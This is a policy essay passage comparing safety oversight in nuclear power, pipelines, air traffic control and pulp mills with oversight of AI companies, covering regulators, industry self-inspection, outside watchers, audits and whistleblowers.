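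The US Navy was short of time to train crews based in Japan before two fatal collisions in 2017. In June, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. Two months later, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. Both ships were based in Japan, where commanders were asking more of a limited number of ships. Ships based in the United States had dedicated training periods between deployments, but the schedules for cruisers and destroyers in Japan did not include any. Crews must hold warfare certifications to show that they can do particular tasks. The GAO told Congress that September that 37% of the certifications for the cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired by June, more than five times the share two years earlier.

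The expired certificates do not fully explain the collisions, since other crews with expired certificates did not crash. The investigations also found poor seamanship, and the McCain's crew misunderstood their steering controls. Still, the collisions were the kind of outcome the Berkeley researchers had feared when they watched a carrier lose two weeks of training in the 1980s. An organization protected from the market can still lack slack if the people who control its schedule can keep asking for more. Air traffic control has also had shortages of controllers.

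### What AI companies are short of

Leading AI companies do not look short of money. In 2025, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round and Anthropic a $13 billion one. Investors provide this money for growth, however, and raising it does not create more experienced reviewers or more weeks before a rival's next release. On the simplest reading of Rose's results, companies with this much cash should be able to afford plenty of safety work. Madsen's result may be the better guide, because a company that is close to beating a rival to a release has a reason to skip one more round of tests. Companies have already shortened some testing before release.

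Computing power may be the most contested resource. Safety researchers need it to test models, train experimental ones and run systems that monitor other AI. Product teams want the same chips to serve customers, and other researchers want them to train the next model. Promising computing power to safety teams does little good if people under pressure to ship products can take it back. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

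Adding reviewers and chips would help, but competition could use up the gain, as Rasmussen warned. If better tools let a company finish its safety tests in half the time, it could run twice as many tests or release the model sooner, and competition favors releasing sooner. A minimum testing period would protect some of the gain if managers could not waive it whenever a rival was about to release something.

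The amount of work needing review has also grown. Claude, Anthropic's model, made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, which Infobae summarized that month. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If an engineer in 2024 spent two hours a day reading 200 new lines of code, they would have had 36 seconds a line. At 45 times the volume, the same two hours would allow less than a second a line.

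A sensible company wouldn't have people review all new code equally closely. Much of it may be tests or internal tools that can't do much harm, and automated checks catch many mistakes. AI can also review AI-written code, so that people can concentrate on the riskiest changes, such as those to security or to the systems that monitor models. This could work well, and a good AI reviewer may notice things that a tired engineer would miss. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same mistake both times, and the people in charge need enough time and skill to notice when this happens.

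A company whose reviewers can't keep up can hire more of them, let the queue grow, or review each change less carefully. Managers will immediately see the expense of hiring or the delays from a longer queue. Less careful review may have no visible effect for months, because most code is fine even when nobody reviews it.

Medallion Juncture had a small version of this problem. New instruments took over a task operators had done by hand, so the operators could work faster and pay less attention. When something went wrong, some people present noticed, but those in charge did not acknowledge it. The newer staff were less experienced and less willing to insist than their predecessors.

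## How regulators and operators produce reliability together

A regulator can keep pressing a safety concern after a plant's own staff have stopped. But regulators have far fewer people than the companies they oversee, so they rely on those companies to find most faults. This reliance worked well at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant around 1990, but it failed on the same company's gas pipelines, at a reactor in Ohio, and in the airspace over Washington.

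### Diablo Canyon in 1989 and 1990

When federal inspectors arrived at Diablo Canyon, a senior radiation protection manager gave them a written list of the plant's four or five worst problems and invited them to check whether his solutions were working. He told the Berkeley researchers that inspectors "don't expect this".

The researchers didn't expect it either. *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) explains that most earlier studies showed companies evading rules, winning over the regulator or doing the minimum. The team had not planned to study regulation. Between September 1989 and June 1990, they interviewed more than 100 people at the plant and watched meetings, control room shifts and refueling shutdowns.

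By one count, between 140 and 150 posts were devoted to quality, safety and compliance, about 125 of them on site. That was over a tenth of the plant's regular workforce of 1,100, and much of the work went beyond what the NRC required. Some of the groups doing this work reported to the plant manager and others to headquarters in San Francisco, so no single manager could easily suppress bad news. The groups also competed to find one another's mistakes. About 130 times a year, the plant convened a special group to work out why something had gone wrong.

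Each on-site post cost the company an estimated $100,000 a year, and each of the two reactors earned $2.4 million a day at full power:

125 × $100,000 = $12.5 million a year

$12.5 million ÷ $2.4 million = 5.2 days

The whole on-site quality staff therefore cost about as much as one reactor earned in five days, so they paid for themselves if they prevented one week-long shutdown a year.

### Why the plant reported its own faults

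The NRC had two resident inspectors at the plant, with an office near the rooms where managers discussed incidents. During a refueling shutdown, as many as 2,000 employees and contractors might be on site. "It's 2 against 2000," one NRC official said. Up to 20 specialists joined the residents for annual inspections, but even then they could not expect to find most of the faults. So the senior resident insisted that the plant find and report its own.

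The NRC backed this up by punishing a fault much more heavily if its inspectors found it before the plant did. Inspectors once found a small error in an appendix to an engineering drawing, seven years after the plant had filed it. The NRC imposed a large fine and made the plant check all its drawings.

Invented figures show why this makes honesty pay. Suppose reporting a fault costs the plant $2 million in repairs and delay, while hiding it costs nothing unless the NRC finds it, in which case the cost is $40 million. Reporting is cheaper whenever

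chance of discovery > cost of reporting ÷ cost if the regulator finds it first

If reporting a fault costs $2 million and being caught hiding it costs $40 million, a 5% chance of discovery (2 ÷ 40) is enough to make hiding it cost as much, on average, as reporting it. If the cost were $2 million either way, hiding the fault would cost less on average unless discovery were certain. The heavier penalty lets two inspectors influence 2,000 people, provided the inspectors have enough access to find a hidden fault occasionally.

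The resident inspectors rarely needed to use their formal powers. They could delay a restart for days, which would cost the plant about $100,000 an hour, so managers thought hard before ignoring an inspector who only "hoped" for a change. Managers occasionally fought a demand that they thought would make the reactor less safe, but they very rarely objected to one because of its cost.

La Porte and Thomas sort companies by how strong the regulator's powers are and by what the company thinks of the rules.

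| | Weak regulator | Strong regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company thinks the rules are too severe | Evasion, or trying to win the regulator over | Resistance |
| Company accepts the rules, or thinks it can do better | Willing compliance | Quality enhancement, in which the company adds stricter rules of its own |

They place Diablo Canyon in the last category. They think three conditions kept it there:

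- Everyone agreed that the technology was both very useful and very dangerous.
- The company constantly rewarded technical quality and did not worry much about what it cost.
- The state utilities commission and, above all, the NRC's residents pulled from outside while the plant's engineers pushed from inside.

The second condition is close to what this literature calls slack, and La Porte and Thomas already saw it weakening as budgets tightened.

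### How the plant earned its money

Diablo Canyon faced some financial pressure even though it did not have to compete for customers. It had cost $5.5 billion to build, and staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) thought the company had spent $4.4 billion of that imprudently. The CPUC's *Decision 88-12-083* (1988) approved a settlement under which customers would pay only for the electricity the plant produced, at a price linked to inflation. The price would start at 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Landmark Accord Reached on Diablo Electric Rates*. At that price, a reactor running at full power would earn about $2 million a day, a little less than the figure the researchers heard later.

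La Porte and Thomas describe the settlement slightly differently, saying the company kept the revenue it earned above 58% of the plant's capacity. In the decision itself, 58% is the forecast used to estimate what the deal was worth. The revenue floor was lower, at 36% of capacity. If the plant performed badly, the company would receive the revenue it would have earned at that level, but it would have to repay the extra from later earnings.

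So the company had a guaranteed buyer but bore most of the cost of any shutdown. Opponents argued that this would tempt it to neglect safety, and CPUC (1989) credits local intervenors with getting the issue examined in detail. The commission thought the arrangement was more likely to encourage safety, because a safety violation could close the plant at the shareholders' expense.

Fear of a shutdown gave managers a reason to please the inspectors, but also a reason to hurry. During the fieldwork, the plant cut one refueling shutdown from about 90 days to about 70, which was worth some $40 million, and finished the next in 58. La Porte and Thomas describe great effort and no accident, but this kind of pressure can reduce a safety margin.

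Diablo Canyon's reliability is hard to credit to a single cause, because the plant had a strict regulator, no rivals, plenty of money, and a large financial reason to avoid trouble with the NRC. The settlement was also less than a year old when the fieldwork began, so it can't explain how the plant's habits started.

La Porte and Thomas are careful about how far their findings apply. They studied one plant in an industry with 110 reactors, and it was already running well, with staff who were proud of its record. They also concede that the extra work might just have been the cheapest way to avoid penalties. The frankness did not last in every respect, either. In 2011, NRC inspector Michael Peck was asking whether the plant could withstand newly estimated earthquakes. Internal emails obtained by the local paper New Times show one supervisor suggesting that an NRC seismologist who was "on our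 side" join a call with Peck.

### The same company's gas pipelines

On September 9, 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes, and the company took 95 minutes to stop the gas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the rupture to a bad weld. According to the NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), the flaw would have been visible when workers laid the pipe in 1956. A pressure test would probably have revealed it later, but state and federal rules exempted old pipelines from testing.

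The company's records described the pipe as seamless. In 2005 and 2010, the state had audited the company's program for finding weak pipes. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to the US transportation secretary, the NTSB criticized these audits for catching almost none of the problems, though many should have been easy to spot. Auditors mostly checked that the right documents existed. In 2005 they did notice that the company had no process for considering automatic shutoff valves. The company responded with a memo claiming such valves would do little for safety, and the state apparently never questioned it.

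A federal pipeline agency oversaw the state regulator, the CPUC, and scored its work in the mid-to-high 90s in the years before the explosion. In a letter to California's governor, the NTSB concluded that the state's "ineffective enforcement posture" had let the company's failures continue for many years. It also pointed to a possible conflict of interest, because the CPUC was responsible for both pipeline safety and customers' bills. At Diablo Canyon, a separate federal agency handled safety.

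Under the pipeline rules, each company wrote its own program for managing its pipes. Coglianese and Lazer recommend this kind of rule where companies differ and results are hard to measure. Officials told the NTSB that such rules are hard to oversee because they set no common standard for checking companies, so an auditor has to judge whether each company's engineering arguments are sound. The NTSB wanted regulators to track results as well, such as leaks per mile, errors corrected in the records, and minutes taken to respond to a rupture. An official approving an AI company's safety framework would face much the same difficulty and would have fewer small failures to count.

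The NTSB found some of the same faults, including inaccurate records and slow shutdowns, in a gas accident the company had in San Francisco in 1981. The gas business therefore had serious weaknesses before the Berkeley researchers admired the nuclear plant, so the twenty years between the two cases don't seem to explain the difference between them. One company can evidently be very careful with one hazard and careless with another, which counts against attributing Diablo Canyon's reliability to a general company culture.

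The contrast may have other explanations besides oversight. A pipeline network is mostly underground and spread over a huge area, so two inspectors with an office could not watch it as they would a plant. People also feared gas pipes much less than reactors.

### Davis-Besse

The NRC's record shows that resident inspectors are not enough either. In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water.

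The previous autumn, NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year to look for cracks in the lid, but the NRC let it run until mid-February. In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made that decision largely to spare the owner money. In 2006 the owner admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections while the agency was relying on their reports, and agreed to pay $28 million.

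*Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the NRC paid social scientists after Three Mile Island to find objective ways of judging how well managers ran their plants. The results were inconclusive and the industry resisted, so the NRC gave up in the mid-1990s and relied more on numerical performance indicators. The incident at the Davis-Besse plant, which Wellock says came "perilously close" to a serious loss of cooling water, led the NRC to bring safety culture back into its inspections.

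Together, San Bruno and Davis-Besse suggest that regulators need both numbers and judgment. The pipeline auditors had too few measures of results, while the NRC had plenty of indicators but had stopped asking some of the questions that might have exposed the failings of Davis-Besse's managers.

### The industry's own inspectors

The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced people to examine each plant. The utilities have a selfish reason to take INPO's advice, because a serious accident at one company could turn the public and the government against them all. The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* refers to this shared risk. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives it as the reason the industry let INPO put pressure on its members.

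INPO works mainly by embarrassing chief executives in front of people whose opinion they care about. At a closed session each year, it shows them their plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, list numerical grades, follow-up, insurance rates and confidentiality among the things that hold plants to account. Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid with visiting inspectors, but it also keeps local residents from learning which plants INPO considers the worst.

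Peer pressure did not stop Northeast Utilities from cutting costs at Millstone for a decade, or Davis-Besse's managers from letting the reactor lid corrode. As Trout noted, INPO also depends on the NRC's power to close a plant. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chair William Reilly told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

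New companies are another difficulty. INPO's Jeff Place acknowledged in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that INPO had communicated little with some new reactor companies, many of them designing very small reactors. These companies don't share the established utilities' memory of Three Mile Island, and may not yet see why an accident at another company would affect them.

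The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, has also become less independent. In February 2025, President Trump told independent agencies, including the NRC, to send significant draft rules to the White House for review. In May, he issued Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide applications for new reactors within eighteen months. In June, he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was dismissed without cause.

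Faster licensing isn't necessarily dangerous, and many people outside the administration thought the NRC was too slow. The dismissal is more worrying for safety. Diablo Canyon's managers took hints from the resident inspectors seriously because they believed the NRC would back the inspectors. A commissioner who can be fired for displeasing the president may hesitate to support an expensive shutdown when the president wants more nuclear power. The effect may not show up in accident records for years.

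### One agency that operates and oversees

Air traffic control has even less separation between operator and regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs the controllers and also oversees the safety of their work. Since 2004, a separate office within the agency has overseen its air traffic division.

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001. The NTSB's probable cause statement, quoted in AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026), begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. A helicopter following the Potomac's eastern bank at the route's maximum height would pass about 75 feet below an airplane landing on that runway.

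The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the investigators' full analysis. It shows how many chances the FAA had to notice the danger:

- Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of airplanes 348 times.
- After a near miss in 2013, a group of the tower's controllers proposed moving or closing that stretch of the route. They tried again in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why higher managers had not acted.
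- The group then asked for warnings on the pilots' chart. The FAA refused, partly because its term "hotspot" applied only to movements on the ground.
- FAA rules required a review of the route every year, but the agency could not show that anyone had done one.
- A computer system flagged 874 possible safety risks in the area over about three years. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of them as near collisions.

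The controllers did report problems, about 40 a year, through a confidential system. But some staff told investigators they feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not talk until her retirement was final. The warnings in Washington went to people whose own organization would have to admit its route was unsafe, whereas at Diablo Canyon a report brought a quick response because inspectors down the hall might ask about it.

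On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes and may well have been overloaded. Investigators found that the tower had enough staff to separate the two jobs, but the supervisor had kept them combined. Until 2023, the tower's procedures required supervisors to record why they combined the jobs. Investigators thought that dropping this small requirement made supervisors less likely to think about the risk of combining them.

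A fully separate regulator might not have moved the route. California's pipeline regulator was separate from the gas company and still missed almost everything. The Army, which did not control the route, also failed to notice how often its helicopters flew too high, partly because it did not collect flight data from them. Still, a separate agency would have had less reason to defend a route it had not designed. The NTSB asked for an independent panel to review the air traffic division's safety culture, and for the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit how the division manages hazards. The NTSB made 50 recommendations in all, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), but it can't order anyone to carry them out.

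### What AI companies have instead

Government testers are the closest thing AI companies have to resident inspectors. The UK set up what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023 and said from the start that it was not a regulator. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, a large team for this work. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of a standards agency that does not regulate companies either. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American body access to major new models before and after release.

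The access can be useful. In a September 2025 post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI says the American testers found two security flaws in an AI agent that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the computer. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also gave the British testers versions of its systems with some safeguards removed, so they could look for weaknesses more efficiently.

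This is real cooperation, and some of the government's testers probably know more about certain dangers than the companies do. But they mostly see the models and safeguards a company chooses to show them. An NRC resident inspector can walk into the meeting where managers decide whether to restart a reactor. The equivalent in AI would be an official who could attend the meeting where executives decide whether a worrying test result should delay a release, and read the same evidence they do.

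The agreements also lack the rule that made it in Diablo Canyon's interest to be honest. A company that tells the testers about a dangerous flaw risks delay and embarrassment, but if it says nothing and they later find the flaw, it faces no fine or order to recheck everything else under the agreements. A company may still report because its staff care or because it wants the help. Those are good reasons, but they are weakest when a rival is about to release a better model.

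The Trump administration seems able to stop releases, as ARI reported, but its unspecified criteria do little to encourage companies to be candid. A company might conclude that reporting a problem to the government is the surest way to lose its release date. Congress has several proposals for a regulator that could block dangerous models, but none was law in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

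The AI industry's nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to support safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and encourage beneficial uses of AI. Members have since agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats. As in nuclear power, a disaster at one company could bring harsh rules for all of them, but the founders did not give the Forum the task of inspecting members, grading them or showing their chief executives a ranking. It can ask a member to delay a release but can't require it, and it has no regulator like the NRC behind it.

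An episode in December 2026 shows how much cooperation between AI companies and the government still depends on goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and told the government about them. The New York Times then reported, according to a summary on Digg, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On December 5, the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause but had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

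The companies behaved rather like Diablo Canyon's radiation manager, bringing a problem to the government before it had to ask. But when the NSA made a request, they apparently felt free to accept only part of it. They may have been right. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because others could make the same discoveries. The NSA is also an awkward overseer, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems and so might prefer some weaknesses to stay secret. Outsiders cannot check whether the restrictions are adequate, and the companies could loosen them without asking anyone.

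## What outside watchers add

Most people who scrutinize a dangerous industry, such as neighbors, journalists, campaigners and former employees, can't give it orders, but they can still make it more reliable. They sometimes find errors that the company and its regulator missed, and that possibility makes hiding a fault riskier. As La Porte argued, they also help managers justify spending on safety. A regulator who expects hard questions from a member of Congress also has a reason to ask the company hard questions first.

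Suppose a regulator has a 5% chance of finding a hidden fault and ten outsiders each have a 2% chance. If they all search independently, the chance that everyone misses it is:

0.95 × 0.98¹⁰ = 0.78

The chance that somebody finds the fault rises from 5% to 22%. But if all eleven rely on the same company report, and the company left the fault out, extra readers add almost nothing. Watchers therefore need their own information and the expertise to understand it. They also need protection from retaliation and standing, meaning a legal right to a hearing. Opponents of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant had unusually good standing and used it for years.

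### The fault near Diablo Canyon

Two geologists exploring for Shell discovered the Hosgri fault in the late 1960s, about four and a half miles offshore from the site where Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was building the plant. Shell kept the data private until the geologists published it in a 1971 article. The regulator's staff learned of the fault in July 1973, when PG&E cited the article in its application for an operating license. This account comes from *Joint Intervenors' Brief in Support of Exceptions* (Fleischaker and Phillips, 1979), written by the opponents' own lawyers, who had no reason to play down their clients' part in the discovery.

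Opponents may have raised the possibility of a fault earlier. The campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap reports in *Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* that a local group asked to call a geologist at the construction permit hearings, but PG&E objected and the licensing board refused to hear the evidence, with one member dissenting. The Committee's account may not be reliable on this, because it also says the geologists discovered the fault when the plant was already 80% built, which is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' dates.

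PG&E thought the fault was no threat. The regulator's staff asked the US Geological Survey for a second opinion, and the argument lasted until 1976. PG&E put the largest likely earthquake at magnitude 6.25 to 6.5, while the Survey put it at about 7.5. Each additional unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. The staff accepted the Survey's figure, so government scientists rather than protesters won the most important technical argument.

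The opponents contributed most in the hearings of 1978 and 1979. They included the group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, which began as an anti-war group and turned to legal action against the plant in 1973, according to its *Our History*. As intervenors, the opponents could call witnesses. Two consultants to the regulator's own advisory committee, Mihailo Trifunac and Enrique Luco, had criticized the way PG&E and the staff were recalculating the plant's strength, but the committee approved the calculations. The intervenors obtained subpoenas that forced both consultants to testify.

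The intervenors accepted the 7.5 figure but argued that PG&E and the staff had then adjusted the calculations so that a nearly finished plant would pass. The advisory committee had conceded that some criteria were "less conservative than those that would be used for an original design", but it thought other factors, including the small population nearby, made up for this. The board ruled for PG&E in September 1979, after 33 days of hearings and more than 10,000 pages of testimony.

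The intervenors made the regulator defend its reasoning against its own advisers on the record, which it might otherwise have avoided. They did not discover the fault or win the case.

### The reversed drawings

On September 21, 1981, the NRC authorized a license for PG&E to load fuel into the first reactor and test it at up to 5% of full power. That same day, a PG&E engineer working on Unit 2 became suspicious of some diagrams. The engineer was responding to an NRC bulletin about whether earthquake calculations matched the pipes that plants had installed. William Dircks, the NRC's executive director for operations, later set out the sequence in *Abnormal Occurrence Recommendation*.

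The two reactor buildings are mirror images in the area concerned. In 1977, PG&E gave its earthquake consultants diagrams of Unit 2. The consultants assumed that both units had the same layout, and PG&E then used their results for the wrong unit.

The engineer told a supervisor, and within a week the plant superintendent had told the NRC's resident inspector. PG&E had to modify 31 pipe supports, and further checks found more mistakes. The Christian Science Monitor's *US panel spots key errors in A-plant's quake safety* reported that NRC investigators thought PG&E had underestimated the weight of some safety equipment. The NRC suspended the license on November 19.

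The engineer deserves most of the credit for finding the error, and the NRC deserves some for the bulletin that prompted the work. The intervenors and the NRC's staff had argued for years about how to calculate an earthquake's effects, but neither had caught PG&E using the wrong building's diagrams. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) admitted in a letter to Congressman Leon Panetta that its staff had not explicitly reviewed that step. The licensing board had even approved PG&E's quality assurance program in July 1981, two months before the discovery, as the Joint Intervenors noted in a later filing.

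Public pressure may have made the error harder to conceal. The discovery came shortly after a two-week demonstration at the plant that led to 1,901 arrests, according to The Press' *More flaws in new N-plant* (1981). But nothing suggests that the demonstrators prompted the engineer to look.

The intervenors had a clearer role afterwards, when the NRC ordered an independent check of the earthquake design and gave them and California's governor 15 days to comment on whether PG&E's chosen reviewer was acceptable. The question was warranted because PG&E had commented on drafts of its consultant's report before the NRC received it, and its representatives had led the NRC to believe they had not seen any drafts. The NRC was investigating this when Dircks wrote.

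### A committee that can only advise

Diablo Canyon also has a permanent group of outside experts, the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee. It came out of the 1988 settlement on the plant's electricity prices, not the earthquake dispute, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution E-5399* (2025). The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the state energy commission each appoint one of the committee's three members, from candidates that the utilities commission selects.

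The members must have experience with nuclear power. At first they received an annual retainer of $8,000, according to PG&E. California's *Public Utilities Code section 712.1* lets them examine the plant every year and make extra visits. They can recommend changes but can't order them.

The committee has the access and expertise that most protesters lack, and it can give critics a hearing. In October 2024, at the committee's request, Bird argued that faults under the nearby Irish Hills endanger the plant (*High Seismic Hazard and Risk at Diablo Canyon Power Plant*, 2024). Bird, an emeritus professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was a consultant to Mothers for Peace and two other groups, and had already presented the same arguments to the NRC. Because the committee has no power, the plant's staff may answer it more frankly, but PG&E can also ignore its advice.

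### Pulp mills and their neighbors

PG&E had no competitors when it dealt with its critics. Pulp mills compete hard and make profits only intermittently, so they are a tougher test of what outsiders can achieve. *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) covers 14 mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All used the same production technology, which made it easier to see the effect of the people around them. The study draws on about 70 interviews, mostly with managers but also with regulators and activists.

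Many managers said they needed a "social licence", meaning that neighbors and the wider public had to accept the mill, whatever the law allowed. One mill spent $13 million on odor control that no law required, and complaints fell from over 300 a year to about 50. At nine North American mills, one standard measure of water pollution averaged 38% of the level their permits allowed. An environmental manager at an American mill said the community provided more of "an incentive to go to my management" and ask for improvements than the federal regulator did.

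Outside pressure also changed the law. In 1988, researchers found dioxin, a very toxic by-product of bleaching with chlorine, in shellfish near pulp mills in British Columbia. Greenpeace and worried consumers pushed the province to adopt stricter rules. Between 1991 and 1998, the highest discharge of chlorine compounds from any of the province's mills fell from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp to about 0.7. The fall was much smaller in the United States, which had no such rules and fewer mills that exported to Europe.

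*Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003), a companion article with more pollution data, credits tighter regulation and political pressure with large improvements over three decades. Regulation did not explain the remaining differences between mills, which depended more on local pressure and managers' attitudes. A shortage of money limited what any mill would do beyond its legal duties.

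The researchers rated managers' attitudes before analyzing the pollution figures, so the ratings could not be swayed by knowing which mills were cleanest. But they could not measure how much pressure each mill faced, and managers may have liked to describe themselves as good neighbors. Pressure also didn't always work. One mill faced active local groups, possible lawsuits and opposition to a new waste dump, and still refused to engage with the community.

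### Delay, misplaced attention and silence

Outsiders don't always push for the most useful improvements. People living near the mills cared most about smell and visible steam, though one manager pointed out that the steam was 99.5% water. An Australian mill went to court three or four times, always over odor. Dioxin was a more serious danger, but nobody could smell it. It became an issue largely because activists understood the science. In AI, a foolish chatbot answer that anyone can copy and share may similarly get more attention than weak security around a model.

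Scrutiny also takes time. The Hosgri fault delayed the review of Diablo Canyon's license by about two years, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Diablo Canyon Seismic Design Evaluation*. Much of that time went to new studies that government experts wanted, so the intervenors were not responsible for all of it. The delay also had some value, because without it the plant might have been running when the engineer noticed the reversed diagrams.

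The worst effect of outside scrutiny may be that companies go silent. A company that expects critics to use every admission against it will admit less, and may even avoid writing things down. One pulp company's environmental manager said the company had built "a virtual wall" around itself. Its silence didn't protect its reputation, because the public heard only the activists' side.

Aviation partly solves this problem with confidential reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain about six weeks earlier and had told their own company, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The FAA then invited pilots to report such incidents, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So since 1976 NASA, which has no power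 over them, has run the system:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic tells NASA about an unsafe event.
2. NASA's analysts may call for more detail, and then remove anything that identifies the person.
3. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and add many of the anonymous reports to a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days.

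The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, so reckless pilots can't use it to escape punishment. People choose what to report, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how often something happens. Someone also has to act on the reports. Controllers in Washington used a confidential reporting system too, but the helicopter route they worried about stayed open until the 2025 collision.

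A similar system for AI would need an organization that staff trust and that can't punish them or their employers. Anonymity would be harder to protect because only a few companies develop frontier AI, and a detailed report about an unusual training run might identify the team that wrote it.

### Who watches AI companies

| Watcher | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Models and some internal information that a company agrees to share | Only what their contract provides |
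| Whistleblowers | Whatever their jobs let them see | Nothing directly, but officials may investigate |
| Journalists | Public records, and what sources tell or show them | Nothing, but they can embarrass a company |
| Authors of scorecards | Published policies, and answers from companies that choose to reply | Nothing |
| Plaintiffs | Internal records, if a court orders a company to produce them | Whatever a court grants if they win |

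Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have technical skill that most outsiders lack, but they depend on the companies for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A company can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. PG&E created the same problem by commenting on its reviewer's drafts, but AI evaluators also have no regulator expecting their reports.

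Scorecards let the public compare AI companies. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades the companies on safety, and its highest grade in December 2025 was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. A low grade may embarrass a company, much as the nuclear industry's private rankings embarrass chief executives. But the nuclear rankings are based on inspections, while the scorecards are based mainly on documents, so a company may be able to raise its grade by publishing a better policy without following it.

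### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors check companies' safety and security claims using confidential information, including training methods, staff interviews and records of how computing power is shared out. An auditor with those records could have checked whether OpenAI's safety team was getting the computing power it had been promised. The proposal describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

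- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors mostly judge a particular system and depend heavily on what the company tells them. The proposal recommends this level for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's word, and looks at risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 would take still less on trust and cover more of the company's systems and decisions.
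- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so even the best audit possible today would leave room for a company to mislead its auditors about something important.

Findings would also go out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, and they want automated monitoring between full audits. They also worry about auditors who depend on the companies for their fees, so they suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditor and company, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI companies, so they know the difficulties well but might also gain from wider auditing. A company could still refuse an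 audit unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required one.

### Pressure on critics

People inside a company usually know more than any auditor, but they have more to lose. *Nuclear Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2013) reports that Paul Blanch, a whistleblower at the company that owned Millstone, was pushed out of the nuclear industry. After the company's treatment of critics put it on the cover of Time in March 1996, it hired Blanch back as a consultant on safety culture. Lochbaum is a close friend of Blanch's and gives only one side of the story. Still, his account suggests that a whistleblower may need a journalist before managers listen.

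In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. The reporting led OpenAI to release former employees from the promise within days, although journalists had no power to order it.

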